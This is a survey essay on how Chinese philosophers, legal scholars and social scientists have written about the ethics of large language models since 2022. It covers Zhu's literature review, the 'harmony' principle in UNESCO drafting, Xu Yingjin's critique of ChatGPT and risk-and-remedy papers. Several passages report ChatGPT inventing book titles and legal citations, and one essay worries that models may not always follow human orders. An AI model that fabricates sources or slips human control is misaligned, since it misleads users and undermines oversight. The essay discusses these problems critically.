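# How Chinese academic literature has framed the ethics of large language models since 2022

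## Chinese writing on AI ethics before ChatGPT, and how it is published

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese philosophers, legal scholars and sociologists have written a large literature on the moral risks of large language models. Most of it is in Chinese, and few people outside China read it. Chinese scholars had already been debating AI ethics for several years. By 2022 they had a stable set of concerns, preferred remedies and a vocabulary partly of their own, which included "harmony" and "symbiosis" as well as privacy and fairness.

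A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT or the Chinese model DeepSeek, is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. During training, it learns which words tend to occur together. *Ethics and governance of general models* (Teng, Wang and Wang, 2022) gives an example: if "bread and jam" is common in the training text, a user who types "bread and" will see "jam" among the suggestions. With enough text and billions of adjustable numbers (parameters), the same method produces programs that write, translate and answer questions. Chinese authors often write "large model" or "general model", which covers both LLMs and similar programs for images.

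Prediction alone does not make a program useful or decent, so developers train it further. Value alignment (jiazhi duiqi, 价值对齐) means making an AI system's behaviour accord with human values or intentions. In *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models*, the English version of a paper from a Chinese journal, Yi, Yao and colleagues (2023) write that a model should understand what people intend, follow their instructions, satisfy their preferences and comply with their ethics. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. English-language alignment research also deals with the risk that advanced systems escape human control. The Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang later became one of the critics of value alignment.

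### How the literature reaches its readers

Chinese scholars look for articles first in the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the main database of Chinese academic journals. For *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, Di Toro (2026) searched CNKI for "AI ethics" and found 151 articles from the first half of 2025 alone. The Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index (CSSCI) is the most important list of journals in the humanities and social sciences, and researchers who survey Chinese debates often use it to filter for quality.

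Many of these journals belong to universities. *Potential Risks of the Application of General Large Model Education* (Wu and Wu, 2024), for instance, appeared in the education journal of East China Normal University. Other journals belong to state academies and scientific associations. Most of the literature comes from the mainland, and a smaller part appears in journals in Hong Kong and Macau.

Public money pays for much of the work, and authors print their grants on the first page. Wang, Wen and Li (2024), in an article on science ethics and "Chinese-style modernisation", list a major project of the National Social Science Fund. *Platform Governance of Safety Risks in AI Foundation Models*, by the legal scholar Zhou (2024), had a grant from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and opens with remarks on AI risks that Xi Jinping made to the Politburo in 2018. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025),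 in a review of AI's ethical problems and their remedies, say that one of their contributions is to meet the state's theoretical needs for the coming five-year plan. Passages like these show whom the authors want to reach. They are poor evidence that a funder dictated the findings, and a foreign reader would be wrong to take them for the argument itself.

The way China assesses research also favours writing in Chinese. According to *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (Zhu, 2022), a recent and radical reform encourages scholars to publish in high-quality Chinese journals to make research more locally relevant. This probably means that more of the best work appears where only readers of Chinese will find it.

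Some writing appears outside the journals, so a search confined to CSSCI journals misses it. Technology companies run their own institutes, such as Tencent Research Institute and Alibaba's DAMO Academy, and invite well-known scholars to publish through what Zhu calls "semi-academic" channels. The anthropologist Xiang Biao, for example, spoke at a Tencent conference about people and algorithms. Companies also present their views at academic events. According to a timeline in TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles a step in the right direction* (2019), the chairman of Tencent's institute presented the company's AI philosophy at a Peking–Stanford law conference in December 2018. Tsinghua University's I-AIIG and Alibaba Group later issued a joint draft on global AI governance and "the Chinese approach". University think tanks publish similar reports, such as Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), a Fudan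 University report on risk and ethics in an age of superintelligence, with advisers from Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the University of Macau.

Scholars also help write the official principles they comment on. Xue Lan, who directs an institute for science and technology policy, chairs the national expert committee that drafted the government's 2019 governance principles for "responsible AI", available in English through DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'*. Zhu gives this overlap as perhaps the main reason to study the academic debate, because the concerns of a few prominent scholars had largely ended up in the guidelines.

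### What Chinese authors worried about up to 2020

Zhu, a researcher at the University of Turku in Finland, published the first systematic review of this literature in October 2022, about six weeks before ChatGPT appeared, so it serves as a baseline. Zhu searched CNKI for "AI ethics" (人工智能伦理) in CSSCI journals from 2011 to 2020 and got 328 results. Zhu removed 55 as irrelevant after checking titles, abstracts and keywords, and another 11 after reading the full texts, which left 262 articles. Zhu read these line by line, whereas a later comparison with the EU used computational methods. Zhu marked every passage that named an ethical issue, a scandal, a proposal or a guideline, and recorded each author's gender and institution.

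The main concerns were as follows. One article could raise several, so the numbers overlap.

| Concern | Articles (of 262) | What authors had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 99 | Intrusion into personal data, including AI surveillance |
| Equality | 95 | Online shops that charge customers different prices for the same product; the digital divide; monopolies |
| Human agency | 88 | Whether AI could be a moral agent, and what would then become of human beings |
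| Responsibility | 58 | Who answers for harm, as when a driverless car causes an accident |
| Security | 50 | Malfunctions; national security |
| Freedom | 49 | Filter bubbles and growing sameness |
| Autonomy | 42 | Users who come to depend on AI |
| Unemployment | 41 | Lost jobs |
| Legality | 39 | AI's place in criminal law and intellectual property law |
| Transparency | 37 | Algorithms that nobody can inspect |

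Privacy ranked first, contrary to a common foreign belief that Chinese people do not care about it. Zhu concludes that Chinese scholars mostly shared the concerns of their colleagues abroad. There were some differences within the categories. Under equality, authors wrote little about sexist or racist algorithms and much about unequal access and the market power of technology companies. Few used the word "freedom", even when they described something that reduces it.

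"Security" later became a prominent word, but before ChatGPT national security was a minority subject in writing labelled as AI ethics. Nearly half of the passages under the security heading dealt with it, discussing either arms races or deepfakes that terrorists and hostile foreign powers could use to sway public opinion. That amounts to fewer than one article in ten.

On the third topic, the place of human agency, authors asked whether a person could marry an AI, or what would follow if machines overtook human intelligence altogether. These questions are close to what many Chinese authors call human subjectivity (zhutixing, 主体性), the standing of human beings as those who know, choose and act. Zhu found two opposed schools. One held that ethics must keep human beings at the centre, and the other doubted this, often saying that Eastern traditions see the relation between humans and machines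 differently. Song Bing, for instance, argued that Confucianism, Buddhism and Daoism share a moral root that does not centre on humans, which would explain why Chinese people fear AI less. Zhu did not treat that claim as settled, because two studies of Chinese online opinion had reached different results, with one finding much long-term worry and the other finding little critical debate.

Of the 262 articles, 166 proposed remedies. Structural reform, such as ethics committees and audits of algorithms, appeared in 73, legislation in 69, a redefinition of values in 64 and ethical principles in 52. International cooperation appeared least often, in 23. Zhu infers that Chinese scholars preferred binding law to voluntary principles. The counts give this some support, but legislation appeared in only 17 more articles than ethical principles, and an article could propose both. China adopted a personal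 data law and rules on recommendation algorithms soon afterwards. Zhu leaves open whether the scholars influenced these measures or the government was tightening control over technology companies anyway.

These writers looked to Europe for models of regulation. Of the 110 articles that mentioned guidelines, 43 cited the EU's data protection regulation, 40 cited its guidelines for trustworthy AI, and 37 cited Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. China's own 2019 governance principles were cited in 21.

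The scandals they cited were mostly foreign as well. Google appeared in 41 articles, Facebook in 32 and Microsoft in 21. The most frequent Chinese companies were ByteDance with 8, Momo with 7 and Baidu with 5, although China had plenty of cases, such as the death of Wei Zexi, which caused a scandal over medical advertising on Baidu. Zhu suggests, without testing either explanation, that authors may have passed over domestic failures to avoid controversy and spread "positive energy", or that journals may have rejected articles that discussed them. In support, Zhu quotes Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, who wrote in an article that was later censored that neither the public nor the government much welcomes intellectuals who criticise society's problems.

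Fame explains part of the pattern. Google's Go-playing program AlphaGo came up 28 times, Microsoft's offensive chatbot Tay 19 times, and the robot Sophia, to which Saudi Arabia gave citizenship, 15 times. All three had been in the news around the world. Fame does less to explain why there was so little discussion of systems that the Chinese government itself had introduced, such as facial recognition for surveillance and social credit.

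Only seven of the 262 articles had an author from the natural or technical sciences. Philosophers and social scientists wrote the rest. The authors came from 198 institutions in every part of the country, but 63 per cent of the articles came from the richer east. Tsinghua University produced the most, with 15.

The review has limits, most of which Zhu states. Its single search term misses scholars who wrote about the same problems under the word "governance" (治理), and who may well have taken a more practical and legal approach. The number of results also changes over time because journals send some articles to CNKI late. The search gave 328 results in January and March 2021, 332 in July, and many more in January 2022. Although the review spans ten years, 289 of the original results dated from 2020, 36 from 2019 and only 3 from all the years before, so the baseline effectively covers two years.

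### Harmony in Beijing and at UNESCO

Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was an influential advocate of the doubts about putting human beings at the centre. He is now dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* (2025). Zeng was the lead drafter of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, a set of fifteen principles that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released on 25 May 2019 and that Tsinghua and Peking universities endorsed the same day. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs, keeps the full text online.

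Many of the principles would be familiar anywhere, such as that AI should serve humanity, respect privacy and dignity, and remain controllable. They also call for continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field). Their distinctive phrase is "optimizing symbiosis" (优化共生). Zhu explains it as a call for symbiosis between humans and AI, drawn from the traditional philosophy of harmony (hexie, 和谐), in which different things fit together without becoming the same.

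In the text itself, the phrase has a narrower meaning. It appears under "Harmony and Cooperation", a principle about working across disciplines, organisations and regions to avoid a "malicious AI race". Zeng's remark in Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) fits that reading, since it describes organisations and countries cooperating to reach "harmony and optimal symbiosis". The wider meaning comes from Zeng's other statements. In a 2019 interview with the Berggruen Institute, which Zhu quotes, Zeng called human-centred principles "somewhat short-sighted" because they describe humanity's relation to nature badly and would no longer suit a world in which AI had become conscious or a moral agent, where humans would have to change as well. About three weeks after the Beijing release, CGTN's *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019) reported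 that Zeng contrasted the human-centric approach of many companies with "harmony between the human and ecology", which Zeng presented as China's point of view. Zhu found that Chinese authors were split, however, so this was one view among several.

The director-general of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, appointed Zeng as one of 24 experts to draft a recommendation on AI ethics. Zhu's account of the drafting follows a report in the newspaper *China Science Daily*. Zeng proposed harmonious symbiosis as a core value, and several Asian and African experts and government representatives approved. Others could not accept the word "harmony" or the phrase "a community with a shared future for mankind", a standard expression of Chinese diplomacy, so the drafters changed the wording.

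Successive drafts show the change. In May 2020, UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) listed "Living in harmony" among its values and asked that AI not threaten "the harmonious coexistence between humans and the natural environment". By September, UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had changed the heading to "Living in harmony and peace" and added "non-humans" to the coexistence. By June 2021 the value had become "Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies", and 193 member states agreed to it under that name in November. Part of the substance survived, since the final text, as Zhu notes, still requires that AI not threaten the coexistence of humans, other living beings and the natural environment.

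The newspaper is the only source for who objected, since the drafts do not record it. The drafts also had more than one origin. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), the United Kingdom asked where paragraph 23 of this value came from and was told it came from Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person is a person because of other people. The matching idea that every human belongs to a greater whole had appeared under "harmony" since the first version. Chinese commentary sometimes presents the episode as a gain for non-Western values in general, and the documents support this reading better than that of a purely Chinese success.

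In China, the word "harmony" met no such resistance. Di Toro points to the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, which a national expert committee issued in 2021 and under which developers should promote "human–computer harmony and friendliness". Di Toro reads this as a Confucian idea, citing Confucius's saying that the noble man is in harmony with others but does not conform to them. The word also matched official language. In *Deep Coordination among Development, Ethics, and Governance of Science and Technology* (March 2022), Zeng welcomed new official guidance on science ethics as a chance for "Chinese wisdom and Chinese solutions" to benefit humankind. That November, China submitted a position paper on AI ethics to a United Nations weapons meeting in Geneva, asking for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable, according to Global Times' *China calls for strengthening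 AI ethical governance* (2022).

### The first work on large models

Chinese laboratories were by then building their own large models. GovAI's *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* studied 26 of them and stressed how closely government, industry and universities worked together on them. The paper by Teng and colleagues, published in September 2022 in the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences* (volume 37, issue 9), is among the earliest in Chinese to discuss the ethics of such models at length. Two of its three authors worked at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which builds such models and helped to fund the paper. The third, Wang Guoyu, is a philosopher at Fudan University.

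The paper starts from two properties of general models. The first is emergence, which means that abilities arise during training without anyone building them in, and unexpected behaviour can arise the same way. The second is homogenisation, which means that developers everywhere use similar designs and many products rest on the same few models, so a flaw in one model spreads to everything built on it. The paper then sorts the ethical problems into three layers.

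- In the algorithm they see uncertainty and unreliable output. OpenAI's image model CLIP was 99.7 per cent sure that a green apple was an iPod once somebody had stuck a label with that word on it.
- In the data they see bias, abusive language and leaks of private information. CLIP also more readily classed men and people under twenty as criminals, and women as nannies.
- In computing power they see carbon emissions, which they treat as a question of justice, because rich countries enjoy the models while poor countries and later generations bear more of the damage.

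The paper's philosophical section draws on Don Ihde, an American philosopher of technology who studied how tools mediate between people and the world. Some tools, such as glasses, extend the body. Others, such as dashboards, present the world in a form that people must read. Teng and colleagues argue that a general model does both, and they call the new relation "human–model (data)–world". A tool of the first kind works well only if it is transparent to its user, and nobody can yet follow the reasoning of a deep neural network. A tool of the second kind must represent the world accurately, but a model reflects only its training data, including its prejudices. Teng and colleagues conclude that people must keep a larger role in the process.

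The paper describes existing remedies as useful but piecemeal. Developers clean the training data, retrain finished models on small sets of chosen examples, and release models in stages. But ethical review is weaker when the company that supplies a model also decides which uses are ethical, because this concentrates power. A widely used filter for abusive language scores a comment by the share of volunteers who find it harmful, so a text that offends in one region may pass in another. The score also doesn't measure how serious the offence is. The paper recommends ethics committees with members from several disciplines, outside review, and considering values from the start of a model's design.

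The paper follows the risk-and-remedy form, listing the ethical risks of a technology and then matching countermeasures, though it includes more philosophy than the form requires. It draws little on harmony or any other Chinese tradition. Of its 29 references, 24 are to works in English, including Stanford's report on foundation models and the American paper that compared language models to parrots. It calls for model output that better fits human values but does not use the term "value alignment", and its list of risks includes neither ideological security nor superintelligence. A year later, Yi and colleagues cited it as a source for their own list of the risks of large models, which began with bias and abusive language.

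## 2023: philosophers ask whether ChatGPT understands anything

Chinese philosophers were publishing articles on ChatGPT by February 2023, three months after its release. In several of the earliest, they focused more on knowledge than on bias or privacy, asking whether the program understands the sentences it produces and what happens to human subjectivity if a machine can take part in conversation and scholarship. They drew moral conclusions because they thought knowing something involved more than producing a correct sentence. People who know a subject can also say where their knowledge ends and who they learned it from. A program that can do neither may deceive its users and weaken the habits on which research depends.

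Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote at least four of these articles. The first, *Where Is Our "Face" in the Age of ChatGPT?* (Xu, 2023), calls the program "faceless" because it hides which individuals supplied its knowledge. Xu saw this as a threat to scientific creativity, since scientists work partly for reputation, or "face". Another article, *"The They", "Self-Deception" and Chat Software* (Xu, 2023), draws on two European philosophers. Martin Heidegger wrote of an anonymous "they" whose opinions people repeat without thinking, and Xu argued that ChatGPT copies those opinions mechanically. He added that it encourages what Jean-Paul Sartre called self-deception.

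### The line between knowing and not knowing

*ChatGPT, Which Lacks the Ability to Build Knowledge Graphs* (Xu, 2023) gives the fullest version of the argument. Xu starts from the claim that every human norm, whether of language, ethics or research, clearly separates what complies with it from what does not. Human knowledge has a similar line, since people can say whether they know something. Statistics deals in degrees, so it tends to turn differences of kind into differences of quantity.

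ChatGPT learns statistically from text that its developers have split into small units called tokens. Xu compares splitting the text to putting fruit in a blender, because it destroys the structure that held each piece of knowledge together. The program's design restores some of that structure, but only as a statistical imitation.

Xu illustrates the difference with a tribal chief who has a superb memory and no knowledge of modern technology. The chief watches a visitor assemble a motorcycle several thousand times and then does it himself. He seems to the rest of the tribe to understand motorcycles, but he has only memorised the order of the parts, so he cannot safely change that order or apply what he learned on a Honda to a BMW. Xu says that ChatGPT can similarly explain Fermat's last theorem in the words a mathematics teacher would probably use, and users wrongly conclude that it knows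 mathematics.

In Xu's terms, the chief lacks a knowledge graph, a map of how the items in a field are related. A mechanic with this map can stop halfway through repairing a cylinder because a part has not arrived, work on the lubrication system, and return to the cylinder without getting confused. Xu holds that ChatGPT could vary the order of the repair steps only if its data already contained that variation.

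Xu's last step is to argue that ChatGPT cannot exclude irrelevant information. Sun Siqi, a computational biologist at Fudan, told it that a company had made 3 million this year and lost 5 million last year, then asked how much the company had made this year. Its answers included a loss of 2 million and a profit of 8 million, both of which used last year's irrelevant figure. In Xu's view, such a system also cannot recognise its own ignorance, so it makes things up. When he asked ChatGPT about the Japanese philosopher Nishida Kitarō, it invented book titles. A New York law firm was fined after relying on law that ChatGPT had fabricated. Xu concludes that the defect follows from the basic principle of LLMs and that more data and computing power cannot fix it.

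He treats this as a question of ethics. He writes that OpenAI understood ethics narrowly, as keeping discriminatory content out of the answers, and paid less attention to honesty about knowledge, which he sums up with a saying from the *Analects* of Confucius about admitting what one does not know. He describes colleagues who used the program well for programming and for planning research, and he does not tell scholars to avoid it. But such users need expert knowledge to catch its mistakes.

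Some of this, including the failed sum, depended on the models of the time, and later models reason much better. Yuan Yulin (2025), in *What Do ChatGPT and Other Large Language Models Get Right?*, reports that OpenAI's o1 model scored 83 per cent on a qualifying examination for the International Mathematical Olympiad, against 13 per cent for the earlier GPT-4o. Xu also thought it hopeless to expect real scientific innovation from ChatGPT, because innovation means redrawing the knowledge graph, as mathematicians did when they approached Fermat's theorem through elliptic curves. This has failed as a forecast about language models, which by late 2026 had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Other tests from 2023 also apply only to the models they examined. Senior communication scholars interviewed GPT-3.5 that July, and the interview was repeated twice. *Human-Machine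 Friendship is as Tranquil as Water* analyses the three transcripts and finds that GPT-3.5 understood questions only at a shallow level.

Xu's general claim about fabrication does not depend on a particular model, but it is incomplete. A system that works with degrees can still give yes-or-no answers, as a thermostat does when it turns a continuous temperature into "on" or "off". Xu would need another reason why a statistical program could not learn to say "I don't know" at the right moments. He also praises MOSS, a Fudan model whose developers connected it to a search tool, and says this removed much of the fabrication. His argument is therefore weaker against a model that can look things up than against one that relies on its training alone.

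### Imagination and the body

*Can Artificial Intelligence Have Imagination?* (Xu, 2023) draws on Miki Kiyoshi (1897–1945), a Japanese philosopher of the Kyoto School influenced by Marx. Miki thought of imagination as the power that joins reason with feeling, and modelled it on the labourer who handles real materials. Xu derives four conditions for imagination from Miki's work: it needs a body that perceives, a will moved by emotion, and practical contact with the world that corrects its images, and it must hold a society together, as shared myths do.

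Xu finds that ChatGPT meets none of them. In one test, he asked it for a scene in which Brutus kills Caesar partly because they love the same woman. ChatGPT had Brutus announce this motive, but a human writer would know that Brutus would be ashamed of it and avoid mentioning it. According to Xu, training on more text would not help, because no statistical rule predicts what an embarrassed person will talk about instead, and one has to work out what that person is feeling from a few words.

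Xu considers the reply that engineers could simply add cameras and other sensors. He answers that in humans, something mediates between sensation and language. To use the verb "enter" well, for example, a speaker must be able to picture an object moving along a path into a container. Engineers might build part of this, and Xu discusses a theory of vision that could help, but he argues that taste and pain depend on biology. A robot could cook from a recipe, but it could not imagine a new dish and then taste it to see whether it worked. A machine that does not reproduce or die would also have only a shallow grasp of love stories and of myths about death. Xu therefore expects AI to remain a tool, however advanced, with no claim to legal personhood.

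The scene with Brutus is weak evidence because it was one request to one program. Xu's remark that ChatGPT could not perceive images was also going out of date as he published it. The editor's note to the fourth issue of the *Journal of Macao Polytechnic University* in 2023 already describes GPT-4 as a model that accepts pictures as well as text. Such progress does not affect the argument from biology, which concerns what a machine is, not how well it performs. But if full human imagination includes the experience of a mortal animal, a machine lacks it by definition and may still write good plays. The legal conclusion does not follow easily either, since companies are legal persons without bodies or imaginations.

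### A tool or a new kind of being

Two of Xu's colleagues at Fudan gave different answers in the roundtable section of a journal's May 2023 issue. In *The Arrival of Post-Anthropocene Civilisation and the Ultimate Question of ChatGPT*, Wang Xingfu (2023) asks whether GPT empowers human beings or tempts them to dethrone themselves. Wang argues that earlier technology changed the world around people, from global transport to the manipulation of atoms, but people still did the thinking. Human civilisation has depended on natural language and the human brain, and GPT moves language onto a machine without the brain's limits.

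Wang Xingfu lists five effects that are already visible or likely:

- Some industries will grow and others will disappear, which harms people whose dignity depends on their work.
- Unequal access may widen the digital divide.
- Students may come to rely on the program and lose the will to learn.
- People may turn to it to avoid one another, which would increase loneliness and weaken the family, religion and democratic politics.
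- The personality it shows its users may be an illusion.

The essay's deeper worry is about transparency and control. Nobody, including the developers, can fully explain how GPT acquired its abilities, so nobody can guarantee that it will always follow orders. Wang Xingfu adds that if a machine can do everything people do and more, arguing about whether it is conscious becomes pointless. The worry about control does not depend on the mistakes ChatGPT made in 2023, and it grows as models improve. Yang Qingfeng and others took up the question of control again in 2025 when discussing superintelligence.

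Wang Xingfu draws on two thinkers for a response. Walter Benjamin wrote that one must cut a burning fuse before the spark reaches the dynamite, which suggests stopping a technology in time. Andrew Feenberg wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in its design. Wang considers the two approaches compatible and would choose between them by judging the situation. The essay gives no test for when a technology has gone too far.

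Wang Jinlin (2023), in *"War of the Gods": New Tool or New Being?*, argues that it is a mistake to regard ChatGPT as only a tool. Wang gives three reasons. First, people are partly formed by how they produce knowledge, and they now produce it together with machines. Second, language forms people even more deeply, and machine-made sentences are entering the common stock of language, much as edited genes might enter the human gene pool. Third, people have always projected their own powers onto something else and then measured themselves against it. In the Middle Ages they projected them onto God, who remained an idea, but now they project them onto a machine that acts in the world, which may make those powers harder to take back.

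Wang Jinlin therefore considers fabricated answers a minor problem, since reliability is "only a matter of time". Wang also thinks the remedies then under discussion don't go far enough. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted AI to develop in line with human values, and an open letter from Elon Musk and others called for a pause in the largest experiments. Wang argues that both proposals still treat AI as a tool and that neither can stop the new being from arriving.

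The claim about language is the easiest to check, because linguists could measure whether people adopt phrases that models use often. Wang Jinlin says people are already adopting them but gives no figures. The essay also relies on ChatGPT's description of how it works, in which it looks up knowledge before answering. This contradicts Yuan's account, in which an LLM on its own has no store of ready-made information to search. Wang Jinlin also asserts without argument that ChatGPT fully understands what people ask of it, which Xu denied.

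These essays revived the older dispute about whether ethics should centre on human beings. According to *Reexamining Anthropocentrism from the Perspective of Systematic Utilitarianism*, a November 2023 article in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, fear of ChatGPT and stronger AI had intensified the dispute.

### Capital behind the conversation

Other philosophers thought that the question of understanding drew attention away from power. Lan Jiang of Nanjing University used psychoanalysis in *Will ChatGPT Swallow Our Surplus Enjoyment?* (2023) to argue that people who talk about ChatGPT are really discussing a "sublime object" onto which they project their fantasies, rather than the program itself. By turning ChatGPT into this object, they accept the limits that a new symbolic order sets for them.

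In *Will Artificial General Intelligence Presuppose an "Axiomatic" Universality?*, Wu Jing (2023) of Nanjing Normal University replied that this puts too much weight on the user's psychology and too little on the technology. Wu wrote the article at the invitation of the Macao journal, which wanted responses to ChatGPT's shock to scholarship. It draws on Marx and on the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who described capitalism as an "axiomatic", a set of rules that explain nothing, can absorb almost anything, and keep control at the centre while the borders move.

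Wu Jing argues that an LLM converts all experience into data that a single system can compare, and that whatever does not fit drops out. Because the answers come in ordinary, friendly language, people trust them. Wu Jing cites researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who found that users with very different technical backgrounds all placed blind trust in a system's output. The argument then draws on research on "model collapse", in which a model trained on text that earlier models wrote gradually loses rare cases and produces more uniform output. Knowledge then appears open, because anyone can ask anything, but its content narrows. Wu Jing sees the same pattern in Deleuze's account of capital, and connects it to Marx's "general intellect", the shared human knowledge that capitalist production builds into machines.

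The evidence for excessive trust and for model collapse doesn't depend on how capable ChatGPT was in 2023, and better answers may even increase trust. The link to capitalism is weaker because it rests mainly on a resemblance. A model owned by a state or a charity would also collapse if its developers trained it carelessly on its own output. Wu Jing's stronger point is that the public cannot inspect the choices built into commercial models. OpenAI is the only AI company the article names, which fits Chinese authors' earlier habit of taking their examples from abroad. The article's practical remedies are smaller and better data sets, open source, and no reliance on any single model.

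### Learning about the world from text

Wu Chengcheng (2025) of Shandong University submitted an early reply to the critics, *Will Philosophers Be Replaced?*, in August 2023, although it appeared only in March 2025. It begins with an experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues, who trained GPT-3 further on Daniel Dennett's writings and mixed its answers to ten questions with Dennett's own. Even experts on Dennett could not reliably tell them apart. Wu Chengcheng takes this as a warning against dismissing such models too easily, though it does not prove that the model understood philosophy.

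The article lists Xu among those who reject learning from large amounts of data altogether. Xu had supported an alternative that needs few examples. He cited a comparison in which a speech-recognition system of that type reached 64 per cent accuracy after 105 training samples, while a conventional one reached 93 per cent after 84,843. He added that the human brain also manages with little data.

Wu Chengcheng answers the claim that human beings need little data to learn by drawing on Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, which describes how things appear in experience. According to Husserl, every act of perception or judgement takes place within a "horizon" of things already familiar, so even a simple judgement about an object draws on a great deal of earlier experience. Learning that seems to need little data therefore relies on a large amount of earlier data. This is a good reply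 to the claim about human learning, but it does less to defend learning from text, since Husserl's horizon comes from living in the world rather than reading about it.

Wu Chengcheng sees other defects in ChatGPT. People live in a world that existed before they thought about it and that remains the same world as it takes in new things. A model has only a copy of that world, which always lags behind it and does not grow by itself. It also lacks the experience of time in which people retain what has just happened and anticipate what comes next. ChatGPT can recall a great deal, but nothing moves it to do so until a user asks. Developers have since built systems that search for new information and carry out long tasks, which weakens the objection as a description of behaviour. Performance alone cannot settle whether such systems have anything like the experience of time that Husserl described.

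Yuan, a linguist at the University of Macau and Peking University, goes further and argues that an LLM is less like the person in the "Chinese room" than like the prisoners in Plato's cave. In the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle, a person answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book without understanding a word. Plato's prisoners see only shadows on a wall but can learn something from them about the objects that cast them. Yuan reasons that if models learned only the form of language, most of what they write would be false. Since most of it is true, Yuan concludes, they must have learned a good deal about meaning.

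To show where this knowledge could come from, Yuan took the first 500 sentences containing the word "table" from a large corpus of Chinese and picked out 33. Together they show that tables have legs and drawers, that they are made of wood, stone or iron, and that people eat, write and play cards at them. They also describe dogs eating crumbs under a table, frightened servants hiding there, and dishes falling when somebody kicks the table over. Sentences containing "hungry" describe the causes and symptoms of hunger and how food ends it. Yuan accepts that a model has no body and feels no hunger, but compares it to a person blind from birth who learns from others that grass is green.

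The sentences prove only that text contains the information, not that a model extracts it. To argue that models do, Yuan relies on conversations with ChatGPT and on the views of Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, who helped to create the technology. Yuan also reports contrary evidence from a 2024 study in which GPT-4 predicted everyday changes, such as those in boiling water, with only about 60 per cent accuracy. Critics took this as proof that LLMs do not model the world, while others replied that 60 per cent without special training shows a partial model. The figure will soon be out of date. Yuan claims only that LLMs have an approximate and sometimes distorted picture of the world, and the success of later models makes that claim more plausible than it was in 2023.

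Yuan's view of fabrication is close to Xu's. A model chooses each word by probability, so some false statements are unavoidable, and fact-checking tools can only reduce them. But Yuan holds that a model can fabricate and still understand, since people also say false things with confidence. A popular Chinese livestreamer, for example, told viewers in 2024 that Marie Curie had won the Nobel Prize in Literature. Neither Xu nor Yuan measured how often models fabricate, so their disagreement is about what the errors show about understanding.

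In *On AI's Understanding and Its Influence on Human Life, from a Philosophical Perspective* (2025), Zhang Qingxiong, another Fudan philosopher, grants that models develop a capacity to understand by learning the logos, or inner order, of the texts they process. He denies that they can establish first principles for themselves, as Descartes required, and doubts that they can reflect on their own limits, as Kant did. Despite these reservations, the article ends by warning that AI could go from servant to master if people consult it before every decision, as the ancients consulted oracle bones, and lose the ability to decide for themselves.

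## 2023 to 2024: lists of risks, and the language of security and stability

While philosophers argued about what ChatGPT understands, many other authors wrote papers that listed risks and proposed remedies, as Teng and colleagues had done in 2022. A typical paper opens with how quickly ChatGPT gained its first hundred million users, calls the technology a double-edged sword, lists several risks, and ends with advice for government, companies and users. The title often ends in "risks and regulatory paths".

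The form suits almost any subject. Chen Yongwei's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2023) uses it for unemployment, inequality, monopoly and energy use, among other problems. Zhou Jinping's *Scientific Research Integrity Risks and Ethical Governance of ChatGPT Application* (2024) pairs three risks to research with three principles. Some papers put a section on causes between the risks and the remedies, as Li Weixin and Wang Xiaoli's *Ethical Issues, Causal Analysis and Regulatory Paths of ChatGPT Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) does. Even a literature review can take this form. For *A Review of AI-generated Content Research* (2024), Li, Hu and colleagues searched CNKI and four other databases, sorted the risks into technical, individual and societal ones, and proposed measures against them.

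### One paper taken apart

Meng Shan, He Yan and Xiang Yan (2024) published *ChatGPT's Ethical Risks and Regulatory Paths* in the social science journal of Kunming University of Science and Technology. They worked in a political education department, a university's international office and a faculty of information engineering, and had a grant from Yunnan province for research on industrial development. They begin their abstract with the claim that the cleverer a technology is, the more fear and unease it arouses. To overcome this ambivalence, they name four risks and eight remedies.

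The abstract gives the remedies in a single list, so the pairing below rests on their wording and order.

| Risk | Closest remedy | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT weakens the position of human beings as subjects | Keep to humanism | General: a value without an action |
| It invades privacy, and its algorithms discriminate | Protect privacy through individual and collective discipline; strengthen the design and supervision of algorithms | Partly specific: a clear target but no standard to meet |
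| It makes cheating easier and encourages academic misconduct | Teach the ethics of science and technology | Partly specific: schools could do this |
| It intrudes on the "ideological defence line" | Take the road of independent development | Partly specific: a direction for industrial policy |
| No single risk | Hold the bottom line in developing technology; combine supervision with guidance; make up for the weaknesses of generative AI | General: would suit almost any new technology |

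A remedy is specific if a reader can tell who should do what, and can check later whether they did it. None of the eight remedies fully meets this standard, although an abstract has little room for detail. The first adds little to the risk it addresses, since the risk is that machines will displace human beings and the remedy is to put human beings first. Independent development is a real choice that costs money, but it would not be enough to protect official beliefs, because a Chinese model can also produce text the authorities dislike.

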